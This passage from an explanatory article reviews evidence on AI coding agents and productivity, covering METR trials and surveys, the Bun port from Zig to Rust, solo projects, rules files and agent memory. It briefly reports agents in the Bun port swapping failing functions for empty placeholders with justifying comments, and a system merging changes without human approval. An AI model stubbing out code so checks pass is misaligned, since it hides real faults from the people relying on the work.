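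The transcripts also leave out everything that people do without the agent. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive over the day. The person with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while most of the others usually ran one. The larger saving might be a real gain from working in parallel, or the extra agents might have been doing less important work.

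The researcher found signs of such work. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that they would not have done about three and a half of them without AI. Those made up 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, made a similar estimate for engineers on OpenAI's Codex. It also calls its estimate an upper bound, since the engineers would have built less, or built differently, without AI.

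*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models this problem as a person with limited time choosing among tasks. It distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. Suppose the recipe site's owner would spend an eight-hour day building one filter by hand. With AI, the filter takes her four hours, and she uses the other four to build a dashboard of visitor statistics that would have taken 32 hours by hand.

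She is twice as fast at her old task and five times as fast across everything she now does, because she has finished in eight hours what would have taken 40 by hand. But she would never have spent 32 hours on a dashboard. If the dashboard is worth as much to her as 12 hours of her usual work by hand, her day has produced the equivalent of 20 hours, so the value of her work has risen 2.5-fold. Cunningham and Whitfill call jobs like the dashboard, where the time saved greatly exceeds the value added, "Cadillac tasks".

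A comparison that uses only a programmer's old tasks would understate her gain from AI, because it ignores her freedom to choose better ones. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) makes this point about estimates based on lists of jobs from before AI. AI can also let her do valuable work that she could not have attempted before. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 31% of 74 respondents named speed on their usual tasks as the main value of coding agents, and 30% named work in unfamiliar code, fields or technologies.

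METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. One of the three questions about value was how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but the medians for the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. We would expect a gap in this direction from the dashboard example, although people's answers can be consistent with each other and still be too high.

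There are several reasons to think the reported gains were too high. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. METR could inspect public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees have estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model makes them up to 12 times as fast, which METR considers very weak evidence.

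### Two dates are not a learning curve

In METR's first trial, 16 developers took 19% more time on tasks when they used AI, while the ten who chose to return for the second trial took 18% less. By then, the returning developers also had better models, different tools and more practice with both. The trials can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of who returned, so they don't show how quickly a programmer improves by working with AI. New developers, who took part during the same months as the returning ones, took only 4% less time with AI, though the two intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference.

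The survey respondents' estimates don't suggest steady compounding either. They said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The multiple rises 54% in the first year and 25% in the second. But these estimates rest on memory and guesswork, and the one for March 2025 falls in a period when METR's trial found that AI slowed down a different group of developers.

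The first trial offers slightly more direct evidence on practice. Becker and colleagues found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor. This doesn't rule out slower learning, or gains from tests and instructions that build up in a project. The maintainer of the browser project, for example, wrote no rules file because it didn't seem worth the effort for nine tasks over a few weekends, but thought it would probably be worth it when using agents in a full-time job.

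## How fast does a piece of software improve over hours and days of joint work?

Hours or days into a project, a developer may have used up the easy improvements and has to build on code the agent wrote earlier, so the pace could differ a lot from the pace on a single task. A pilot experiment by METR covers a full working day, and a few developers have published detailed records of projects lasting one to three weeks. These developers' software often grew very quickly, but their daily output didn't keep rising.

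### Eight hours on one script

In METR's pilot, all participants tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of examples. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

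Both groups in the pilot had a model and there was only one task, so it avoids the refusals and withheld tasks that weakened METR's second trial. But it compares only two models, and the figure of 1.8 is provisional because the researchers published the pilot as an unpolished note with less review than usual.

If one group works 1.8 times as fast as another, its script may be much faster at the end of the day or only slightly faster. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group cuts the script's running time from 60 minutes to 30 in eight hours, and the Fable 5 group gets there 1.8 times as fast, in 4.4 hours. If each group cuts the running time by its own steady percentage every hour, the Fable 5 group's script will take 17 minutes after eight hours. If both groups instead run out of good ideas at around 30 minutes, it might take 28.

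A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides a much longer record of a similar task. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have made 82 recorded improvements since May 2024, cutting the time to train a language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each 1% of extra speed took roughly 16 hours of human work, though it stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. At that rate, an eight-hour day yields a speedup of half a percent on average. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so many days probably yielded no improvement.

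If each 1% gain in speed took 16 hours, the training script's speed would grow exponentially with the hours worked, even though the people improving it would work no faster than when they started. A program's rapid improvement is therefore not evidence that gains in how fast people work are compounding. Developers may also be getting better at their work while the script improves less each hour, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find.

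METR also had six models work on the speedrun alone, with up to $10,000 for each run. For the same money, people would improve the speed by about 4%, at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. Opus 4.8 managed about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The models started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, and The Decoder notes that newer models could do better. The comparison doesn't include people working with agents, so it doesn't measure how much a person adds to an agent's work.

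### Eleven days on Bun

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must make sure the program releases memory it no longer needs. Mistakes in doing this had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many such mistakes because its compiler rejects them before the program can run. In May 2026, Sumner had agents translate Bun into Rust while keeping its behaviour the same.

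Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the work, including an hourly log of the commits. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the port.

Before any translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and Sumner read their results. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

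Sumner organised the port into about 50 workflows. In a typical workflow, one agent did the work, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents ran at once. For most of the 11 days, he read their output and, when something went wrong, had Claude change the workflow's instructions. Two minutes into the first full run, for example, the agents were interfering with each other's unsaved changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when functions didn't compile, agents began replacing them with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

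Adding up the hourly log gives these daily totals:

| Date in May | Commits | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 796,000 |
| 5 | 384 | 249,000 |
| 6 | 3,806 | 345,000 |
| 7 | 670 | 66,000 |
| 8 | 308 | 34,000 |
| 9 | 172 | 36,000 |
| 10 | 55 | 5,000 |
| 11 | 590 | 64,000 |
| 12 | 341 | 169,000 |
| 13 | 127 | 17,000 |
| 14 | 1 | 150 |

The number of lines peaked on the first day and the number of commits on the third. Both then fell steeply, apart from a partial recovery on May 11 and 12, when a single commit added 138,000 lines. The daily totals mostly reflect changes in the kind of work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days and the repair of compiler errors at about 12 hours. During the translation, agents produced whole files that didn't run yet. On May 6 they worked through some 16,000 compiler errors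 in many small commits. The log also includes every rewrite, so it totals nearly 1.8 million lines, while the merged version added 1.01 million.

The number of failing tests is a better measure of how close the port was to working. When the agents first ran Bun's automatic checks on the project's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 did, and after another day and a half every test passed on Linux. Progress slowed from about 475 files a day to about 15. But a single early repair may have fixed dozens of files, and the last failures were probably the hardest, so the agents hadn't necessarily become less productive.

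Some delays came from the rented computer rather than from writing code. Sumner had forgotten to raise its disk speed, so one slow search could freeze it for minutes. The computer also ran out of disk space and crashed several times during testing.

Sumner estimates that the port cost around $165,000 in computing and would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year by hand. But he also writes that the team would never have spent that year, and would realistically have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. As with the recipe owner's dashboard, the time saved may greatly exceed the value added. The value is probably still considerable, since the new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs and uses 609 megabytes of memory instead of 6,745 after 2,000 builds of a sample project, though some of these gains come from work done after the port.

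### What remained after the merge

Sumner merged the port on May 14, once every test had passed on all six platforms. He was ready to commit to the new version, but not to release it. Claude Code began using it in a version released on June 17. More than nine weeks after the merge, Willison (2026) noted that the public could still get the new version only through canary, Bun's channel for early test versions. The 11 days therefore cover only the work until the tests passed, and the time to an ordinary release was several times longer.

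The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before the port and then broke), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig's "assert" check always runs the code inside it. The agents translated one of these into a similar Rust check, which the compiler removes from release builds along with the code inside. This broke live updating of some web pages for users, though it still worked in the developers' debug builds.

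Another regression came from a placeholder that an agent had left in the code. It lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Both faults appeared only under conditions that the tests evidently didn't reproduce.

The team also completed 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to find those that break it. Fuzzing led to about 15 more pull requests. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees, and Sumner expects the team to reduce this share over time. He didn't record how many hours people spent on all this, so his comparison with three engineers working for a year covers only the first part of the work.

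### Why a port is a favourable case

When agents port a program, they can learn most of what the new version should do from the old one. If the owner of the recipe site ported it to another language, the old code would already hide her draft recipes, and the agent could copy that rule without being told. She would also have few design decisions to make and little need to show each version to visitors. A port therefore relies mostly on the fastest of Ng's three loops.

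Bun also had an unusually large set of tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks on one version of Linux. The team had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so it could run the same tests on both the Zig and the Rust version. A new product starts without such tests. Someone has to decide what each one should check, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both.

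A port is also easy to divide among many agents. Each of the 1,448 files had its own original to follow, and the compiler later produced a list of errors that Sumner could split in the same way. Adding agents helps less with a new product if everything depends on one decision its owner hasn't made yet.

Other ports have gone well under similar conditions. In a Hacker News discussion, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Simon Willison describes having Codex port a Python program that reads web pages to JavaScript. Codex worked for more than four hours against a set of 9,200 existing tests. Willison writes that he had struggled to find a task that justified such a long run, which suggests that these tasks were uncommon in his work.

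### Building something new in eight days

In *From Zero to Post-Production in 1 Week*, the programmer Fabio Akita describes using Claude Code to build four connected applications from scratch: a chat bot, a newsletter service, a podcast generator and a blog. He finished with 274 commits, 1,323 tests and about 16,000 lines of code, not counting the tests.

Akita started without a complete specification and added many features only after something went wrong. For example, he built a pre-publication check after a newsletter went out with an empty section. The project's rules file grew the same way, to 702 lines.

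He decided what to build and often interrupted the agent when it made things too complicated. For the email system, the agent proposed tracking each message through eight possible states, and he cut the number to four. He also told the agent things it didn't know, such as that Yahoo blocks programs that don't behave like a real browser. Automatic checks ran on every commit and took about 22 seconds. By his count, they caught a real bug more than 50 times.

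He made 4, 41, 49, 29, 30, 40, 26, 31 and 24 commits on the nine dates in his log, which he counts as eight days. After the first date, he averaged 37 a day over the next four and 30 over the last four, so he kept up most of his pace but didn't get faster. Only 101 of the 274 commits added features. Most of the others fixed bugs, improved security, added tests or documentation, or prepared the software to run on a server.

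Faster coding didn't shorten every step. When Gmail was sending Akita's confirmation emails to spam, he and the agent found the cause and deployed a fix in about 25 minutes. But a sender's reputation takes a day or two to recover, so the emails began reaching inboxes again only the next day.

Akita estimates that a small senior team would have needed 10 to 15 weeks for the same work. He based the estimate on his own count of 180 to 200 features and an assumed time for each. He notes that he worked alone and had no outside reviewers to wait for. His log ends two days after the first newsletter reached subscribers, which is too soon to judge how much repair the system would need.

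### A project that kept stopping

Two weeks earlier, Akita had used the same agent to build FrankMD, a browser-based text editor. He concentrated on features and put off most of the testing and tidying. One file grew from 506 lines to a peak of 4,990 over the first 54 commits. When it was close to that peak, he wrote the first unit tests for the browser code (tests that check small parts in isolation) so he could split the file up safely.

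He then stopped adding features six times to reorganise the code, which took hours each time. The first two rounds shrank the file to 1,803 lines, but new features brought it back up to 2,739. It ended at 1,576, with much of the code moved to other files. FrankMD took 19 days and 212 commits, or 11 a day, compared with about 30 a day for the later project if you count all nine dates.

Akita attributes the difference to tests, automatic checks and constant small clean-ups. This is a reasonable explanation, but two projects can't establish it. He built FrankMD first, so he may have carried lessons from it into the second project. The projects also differ, since one is an interactive editor and the other mostly runs scheduled jobs. Smaller commits may also explain part of the higher count. The history of the large file is stronger evidence, because it shows him repeatedly stopping to undo the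 effects of his earlier work.

### Why success stories can't give an average

Someone who abandons a project after four days has little reason to write about it. On May 9, when the Rust version of Bun already passed 99.8% of its tests, Sumner still saw a "very high chance" that he would throw out all the code, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. If he had, he might never have published such a detailed account, and the failure would be missing from the record of week-long projects.

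Suppose 100 developers each start a large project with agents. Ten work ten times as fast as they would by hand, 60 work 1.2 times as fast, and 30 finish nothing. If we count those 30 as zero, the average speed is 1.72 times that of working by hand. If only the ten fastest publish accounts of their work, readers see an average of 10. Collecting more accounts doesn't correct this average, because 1,000 such developers would publish 100 accounts, still averaging 10.

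The people and resources in the published cases are also unusual. Sumner had been working on Bun for five years, and had a new model and $165,000 worth of computing. Akita has 30 years of experience. Anthropic reports that individual developers there migrated ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, in a month. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many migrations they started and gave up. Anthropic sells the models it used, so it has a commercial reason to publicise successful migrations.

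The same selection should favour projects that sped up, since those are the most likely to end well, yet neither Sumner's nor Akita's daily output kept rising. This is only weak evidence against compounding. If speed grew 3% a day, it would be about a third higher on the eleventh day than on the first, and the change from translating files to repairing them would completely hide a rise of that size in Bun's log.

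To estimate an average, researchers would have to choose projects on their first day, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and follow all of them, including abandoned ones.

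## Do notes, tests and practice make the next task easier?

Akita credited regular testing and tidying for the pace of his second project. Some developers go further and spend part of every task preparing for the next one. If gains from AI-assisted programming compound anywhere, these developers' projects are a likely place.

### From a review comment to a later task

Every, a company that publishes newsletters and builds software, calls its method compound engineering. *Compound Engineering* describes the method as a four-step loop. The developer and the agent plan a change, the agent writes it, and they review the result. In the fourth step, they record what they learned in files the agent will find. General preferences go into CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's rules file, and solutions to particular problems go into a searchable folder. The developer then asks whether the system would catch the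 same problem automatically next time.

Every's *My AI Had Already Fixed the Code Before I Saw It* (2025) gives an example from Cora, the company's email assistant. The feedback on pull request 219 was that it contained too many tests. Under Every's method, a comment like this becomes a line in CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads at the start of every later session. In a later pull request, Claude Code removed surplus tests before the developer had looked at the code, citing the feedback on 219.

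Every also saves whole procedures. To build a feature that detects when Cora's users are frustrated, the developer gave Claude a sample conversation and had it write a test. The feature detected the frustration in four of ten runs. Claude examined the six failures, found that the feature was missing polite phrases such as "Hmm, not quite", and revised the feature's instructions until it passed nine times out of ten. The developer then saved the procedure in CLAUDE.md for the next feature of this kind. Since the ten runs repeated one test, they are weak evidence of how the feature handles other conversations.

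The company Every claims that this way of working lets it run five products with teams of mostly one engineer, and that an hour spent building a review agent saves ten hours of review over the next year. Every promotes the method, and it offers no comparison with similar teams that skip the fourth step.

Every also recommends spending half of all engineering time on improving the system, which is 1,000 hours in a 2,000-hour working year. If each of those hours saved ten, a developer would save 10,000 hours a year, five times as many as they work. The ten-to-one return can therefore hold only for the first few improvements. At that rate, someone who spends 400 hours a year on review would have no review time left to save after 40 hours of improvements. Meanwhile, a developer who follows the half-and-half rule has to build features twice as fast as before to deliver the same number.

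### KubeStellar Console

Andy Anderson of IBM Research gives a more detailed account in *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026). In December 2025, he began using Claude Code and GitHub Copilot to build KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing groups of servers. He writes that features came quickly for two weeks, and then each fix began to break several other things. He was soon spending more time reviewing and undoing changes than he would have spent writing the code himself.

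He responded by writing a rules file, which began as a list of things the agents should stop doing. He also wrote a guide to the dashboard's components that covered about 90% of his reasons for rejecting the agents' pull requests. By his account, the agents stopped repeating the same mistakes. He then spent about four weeks on tests. In an article for the CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, he reports 63 automated workflows, 32 nightly test suites and 91% test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run). Over 82 days, he accepted about 81% of pull requests.

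The tests had to be reliable as well as numerous. A drag-and-drop test passed only 85% of the time because of a timing fault, so it blocked good changes at random. Anderson spent three days fixing it. With ten such tests, a good change would pass all of them on the first try only about 20% of the time.

An average acceptance rate can't show whether the agents improved, and the project's rules could also raise it. An automatic system tracked acceptance by type of work and stopped assigning types that usually failed. One type had 11 pull requests accepted and 129 rejected. In Anderson's later count over 100 days, the overall acceptance rate was 86.3%. Leaving out that one type would raise it to 88.5% without any change in the quality of the other work.

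The monthly figures are more useful:

| 2026 | Pull requests merged per day | Commits per day | Issues closed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (16 days) | 16 | 44 | 4 |
| February | 29 | 32 | 8 |
| March | 40 | 45 | 32 |
| April (26 days) | 81 | 91 | 150 |

Anderson sees compounding in these numbers. But between January and March, merged pull requests rose 2.5-fold while commits barely changed, so part of the rise may only reflect smaller pull requests. In April both doubled. Anderson credits Hive, a system he built to run several agents at once, and says the underlying model didn't change. But Hive was only about a week old, and by his count it merged a little over 20 pull requests on its own that week, about 1% of April's total, so something else must explain most of the increase. If it was more agents working in parallel, the extra output came from extra computing, and no single round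 had to become easier. Hive also merges changes without human approval, so that part of the work no longer had a human in the loop.

The project does show that one chief maintainer, with this many checks, can keep software working while dozens of changes arrive every day. Anderson acknowledges that it is a single case and that he would not have written about a system that failed. To find out whether the notes caused any of the improvement, someone would have to give agents the same tasks with and without the notes.

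### Rules files in controlled tests

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written their own rules files. AGENTS.md is a common name for a rules file that any agent can use. The agents tried each task with no rules file and with one that an agent had generated. They also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' file. Tests decided whether each solution worked.

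| Rules file | Projects | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an agent | Popular | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by an agent | Lesser-known | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers | Lesser-known | +2.4% | about +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but files written by developers did significantly better than files written by agents. The agents did follow their instructions. They used uv, a package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Many rules files include a project overview, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

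The experiment may understate how much a good rules file helps in ordinary work. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the 138 task descriptions as precise specifications, so the agents already had much of the information that a rules file might have added. For the recipe site, such a specification would have included the rule that drafts must stay hidden. The measure of success also leaves out preferences such as Every's wish for fewer tests, because code can work without following them.

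A smaller experiment with newer models also found that notes had no clear effect on success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared no notes, a full rules file, and a folder of notes that the agent could consult when needed, on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code completed 53% of its tasks without notes and 56% with either the rules file or the folder. Codex completed 59% without notes, 57% with the rules file and 53% with the folder.

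Khatri examined solutions that had nearly passed and found that the agents had mostly failed for lack of skill. In one case, the agent built the right optimisation but introduced a bug that no fact about the project would have prevented. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Khatri calculated that it had a 43% chance of missing even a 30-point difference in success rate.

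Notes may save time even where they don't raise the success rate. One project's notes warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. The result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory. He also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which rules files shortened running times. If the effect is real, it doesn't compound, because the warning would save about the same ten minutes on the hundredth task as on the first.

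Rules files might instead help later by keeping the code tidy, a benefit that tests of single tasks can't detect. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied open-source projects that had adopted agents as their first AI tool. In projects without rules files or similar configuration, a standard measure of how hard code is to follow rose by 53%, and commits rose by 38%. In projects with them, the increases were 27% and 28%.

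This comparison was observational, and the two groups differed from the start. The projects with configuration were more popular and had more pull requests, so their teams may also have reviewed code more strictly or used better models. Some may have written their configuration files only after adopting agents. The published margins of error are also wide. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the gap between them is about 1.3 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

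### Agents that remember earlier tasks

Besides a rules file, an agent can keep a memory that it updates as it works. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes using memory to resume interrupted work from using it to carry a strategy over to a new task. Resuming saves the agent from rereading files and repeating failed attempts, but this helps only with the current task. For gains to accumulate across tasks, strategies would have to carry over.

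*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this with an agent that worked through 12 rounds of code repairs in which similar kinds of problems kept returning. After each round, the agent could propose a skill (a short instruction for later use), which the system stored only if it passed tests. Across 27 runs with the tasks in random order, an agent that looked up skills only for the same kind of problem scored 0.055 higher on average than one whose memory never changed.

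When the agent applied its whole memory to every problem, it scored about 0.008 lower than with no updates. An instruction that helps with one kind of repair can evidently hurt another. The gain therefore depends on similar problems coming back, which the benchmark ensures. An average over all 12 rounds also doesn't show whether the agent was still improving at the end.

Memory can mislead an agent within a single job too. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an experiment that paused 32 runs on AI research tasks near their midpoint. Agents then continued from the same solution, with or without a record of what they had tried. The record usually improved the next solution, but in a smaller number of cases it preserved a wrong early conclusion or kept the agent refining an approach it should have dropped.

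*Learning to Commit* (2026) warns that such errors can compound when an agent writes its own lessons and nobody checks them. It instead has the agent attempt an old change from the project's history without seeing the developers' solution, then compare the two. In Every's loop, a person's review comment provides a similar outside check. This is a reason to expect better lessons when a person reviews the agent's work than when the agent judges itself, although none of these experiments compares the two directly.

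### Stale, contradictory and crowded notes

Suppose the recipe owner later lets paying members see her drafts. If she forgets to update the old line in her rules file, the agent may hide the drafts from members too. The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment followed instructions closely, and an agent that does this will also follow outdated ones.

Few teams seem to maintain their notes. In the company projects that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied, 73.8% of rules files and similar configuration files never changed after they were first saved. Some of these files were only months old and may still have been accurate. But Every's loop depends on notes that grow with each task. If a team writes its rules once, any gain from them looks more like a steady gain than one that compounds.

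As notes grow, they can contradict each other. Anderson warns about rules files that keep getting longer while nobody knows which rules work. One rule might require thorough testing of every change, and another, added after a review like the one at Every, might call for fewer tests. A person can usually guess which rule applies, but the agent may follow a different one each time.

A rules file also takes up part of the model's limited input in every session. Khatri cites research by Liu and colleagues showing that models often use information in the middle of a long text poorly. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length, but the developers' files they tested averaged 641 words and the longest had about 2,000. A file that grows for years could be much longer. Storing notes by topic and reading them on demand, as Every does with its solutions folder, leaves more room, but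 the agent has to find the right note.

### Experienced users, or the ones who stayed

The person using the AI may also improve with practice. Anthropic (2026) compared newer users of its Claude models with long-standing ones, who had used Claude for at least six months, according to PPC Land. The sample covered about a million conversations from one week in February 2026, including many that weren't about programming. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, according to The Decoder. The gap was 3 points after adjusting for task type, and about 4 after also adjusting for model, country and use case.

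The Decoder takes this as evidence that skill improves with practice, but the comparison is between different people in the same week, not the same people over time. According to a summary by Business Data Solutions, the report discusses two other explanations. People who signed up early may have been more capable to begin with, and people who got poor results may have left.

Suppose 100 people start using an agent. Half of them succeed on 70% of their tasks and half on 60%, so the average is 65%. Six months later, ten of the stronger half and 40 of the weaker half have quit. The average among the remaining users is 68%, 3 points higher, even though nobody has learned anything.

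One participant in *Evolving with AI*, a programmer with more than ten years of professional experience, had stopped using AI and complained of wasting time finding the right prompt. To tell whether average results improve because programmers learn or because those who struggle quit, researchers would have to keep giving comparable tasks to those who quit.

METR's first trial followed individual developers and found no clear learning effect early on. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) offers a hint of faster learning. It compared work with and without an agent at a robotics company on two separate days. The developers had little experience with agents, and on most tasks their results were worse with the agent. By the second day, the gap in code quality and readability had narrowed, but the gap in whether the code worked mostly remained. The researchers had also reconfigured the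 agent between the two days, so the improvement came partly from the new configuration.

Survey answers suggest that what programmers learn is changing. Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported relying less on learning programming languages and libraries, and more on designing software and directing agents. Among 331 Microsoft developers in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 37% described doing work they previously couldn't do. They were learning new skills with AI while writing down knowledge for it that they had never recorded. Much of that knowledge presumably came from years of programming without an agent.

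### Learning a library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still pick up such knowledge when AI helps them. They had programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and then take a quiz. They randomly chose which programmers could use an AI assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports 52 participants, mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio.

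Participants with AI scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group took about 23 minutes to do the tasks and the other group took about 25, a difference that chance could explain. So on average, the AI group learned less without saving a meaningful amount of time.

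InfoQ reports that people in the AI group who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The participants chose how to use it, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked more questions, and these scores can't prove that asking questions protects learning. Among Balepur and colleagues' students, those who pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically also tended to understand their code less. Novices with an agent wrote programs that worked as well as those of more experienced students but understood them less well, which someone who sees only the finished software could easily miss.

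Trials outside programming suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on whether people do the practice themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one in which about 1,000 high-school students could use a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics. Their scores rose by 48% on practice problems but fell by 17% on a later exam without AI. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves and received feedback from an AI system. Most of the measured skills improved by about one standard deviation.

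The Trio trial tested people right after a single short session, so it doesn't show what happens after months of work. But its results matter especially for human-in-the-loop work, because the person's main job there is to judge what the agent produces. A developer who never learned how a library fails will probably miss some faults in code that uses it. Those faults stay in the project, and the agent may copy them.

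### Where the gains level off

The gain from notes plausibly grows for as long as the owner keeps correcting the same mistakes. Suppose such corrections take up a quarter of each round. Notes that prevented all of them would make her at most 33% faster. If her first guide covered 90% of them, as Anderson says his did, she would already be 29% faster, and all later notes could add only about four percentage points. New features bring new rules to write down, but writing them down mostly maintains the gain.

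The gains from tests can build up more, because each test keeps checking its feature while the agent works on others. This lets the owner give the agent larger tasks and check less by hand. But every new feature needs new tests, so a growing project needs more of them just to stay as well protected. The owner also still has to decide what the product should do, and once tests catch most accidental breakage, her decisions and reviews take up most of the remaining time.

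The benefit of an agent's stored strategies should level off once the agent has met the common kinds of problem in a project, and rise again if a new kind appears and then recurs. The user's skill at directing agents probably has a limit too. Long-standing users on Anthropic's platform are only a few points ahead of newer ones, so the gain from this skill is probably modest, even if practice explains the whole difference.

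The owner could come to understand her own code less well even as her notes and tests accumulate. If the agent writes the search, the filter and their tests, she can accept all three without learning how any of them works. Her notes would preserve the rules she already knew, but they wouldn't help her recognise a fault that no written rule covered.

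## Does growing complexity cancel the gains?

The code can also slow the recipe owner down. Suppose the agent puts the rule that hides her drafts in the search code, then copies it into the filter code because that is quicker than building one shared version. When she later lets paying members see drafts, someone has to find and change both copies, and missing one causes a bug. The term "technical debt" compares such shortcuts to a loan, with the time saved as the amount borrowed and the extra work on later changes as the interest. If a shortcut saves an hour but adds five minutes to every later change it affects, the extra work exceeds the time saved by the thirteenth such change.

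If a programmer throws away a prototype after a week, the shortcuts in it won't slow her down later. In a project she keeps extending, technical debt from shortcuts is a likely source of the drag in the simple model of growth, and it could eventually cancel what the agent adds.

### Eighteen hours over five evenings

In *Failing Faster*, the programmer Dave Thomas describes a drawing program he had written by hand over about eight years. It began as a version of PIC, a picture language from the 1970s, and had grown to include scripting and animation. The code no longer built with current tools by the time he tried Claude on it, but Claude got it running. Thomas then had Claude combine the language from one version with the animation from another, and within an hour all the tests passed. For a week, he added feature after feature at a speed he found intoxicating.

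In the second week, features took longer and longer to add. A change would break something else, and repairing that would break the first thing again. Thomas had been reviewing the changes and steering the work, so this wasn't vibe coding. But when he read through the code, he found a lot of duplication, local fixes to general problems, and many special cases. He stopped adding features and started reorganising. He had often seen code like this as a consultant, but teams used to take 18 months or more to produce it, while he had done so with AI in 18 hours over five evenings.

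Thomas doesn't blame the AI, because he had chased features and neglected upkeep, as those teams had. His account doesn't show whether the agent wrote worse code or only more of it. If he added as many features in 18 hours as a team used to add in 18 months, each feature brought no more debt than before, and he reached the same point sooner. If he added a tenth as many, each brought ten times the debt. Some of the mess may also date from the years before Claude.

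### Projects that adopted Cursor

Separating these possibilities requires many projects and a comparison group. One study compared 806 open-source GitHub projects that had added configuration files for Cursor, the editor most developers in METR's first trial used, with 1,380 projects that had the same main language and similar recent activity but no sign of Cursor. It used a difference-in-differences design with data from January 2024 to August 2025.

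In the first month after adoption, commits rose by 55%. In the second they were 15% above what the comparison projects would predict, and after that the gain disappeared. The number of lines added nearly quadrupled at its peak, but this gain was also confined to the first two months. The averages over the whole period after adoption look like this:

| Measure | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
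|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% | No |
| Lines added per month | +29% | Yes |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | No |
| Code complexity | +42% | Yes |

Static analysis warnings and code complexity both stayed high after the gain in speed had disappeared. Static analysis checks code for likely faults without running it. The complexity measure estimates how hard the code is to follow, and gives nested conditions more weight than simple ones.

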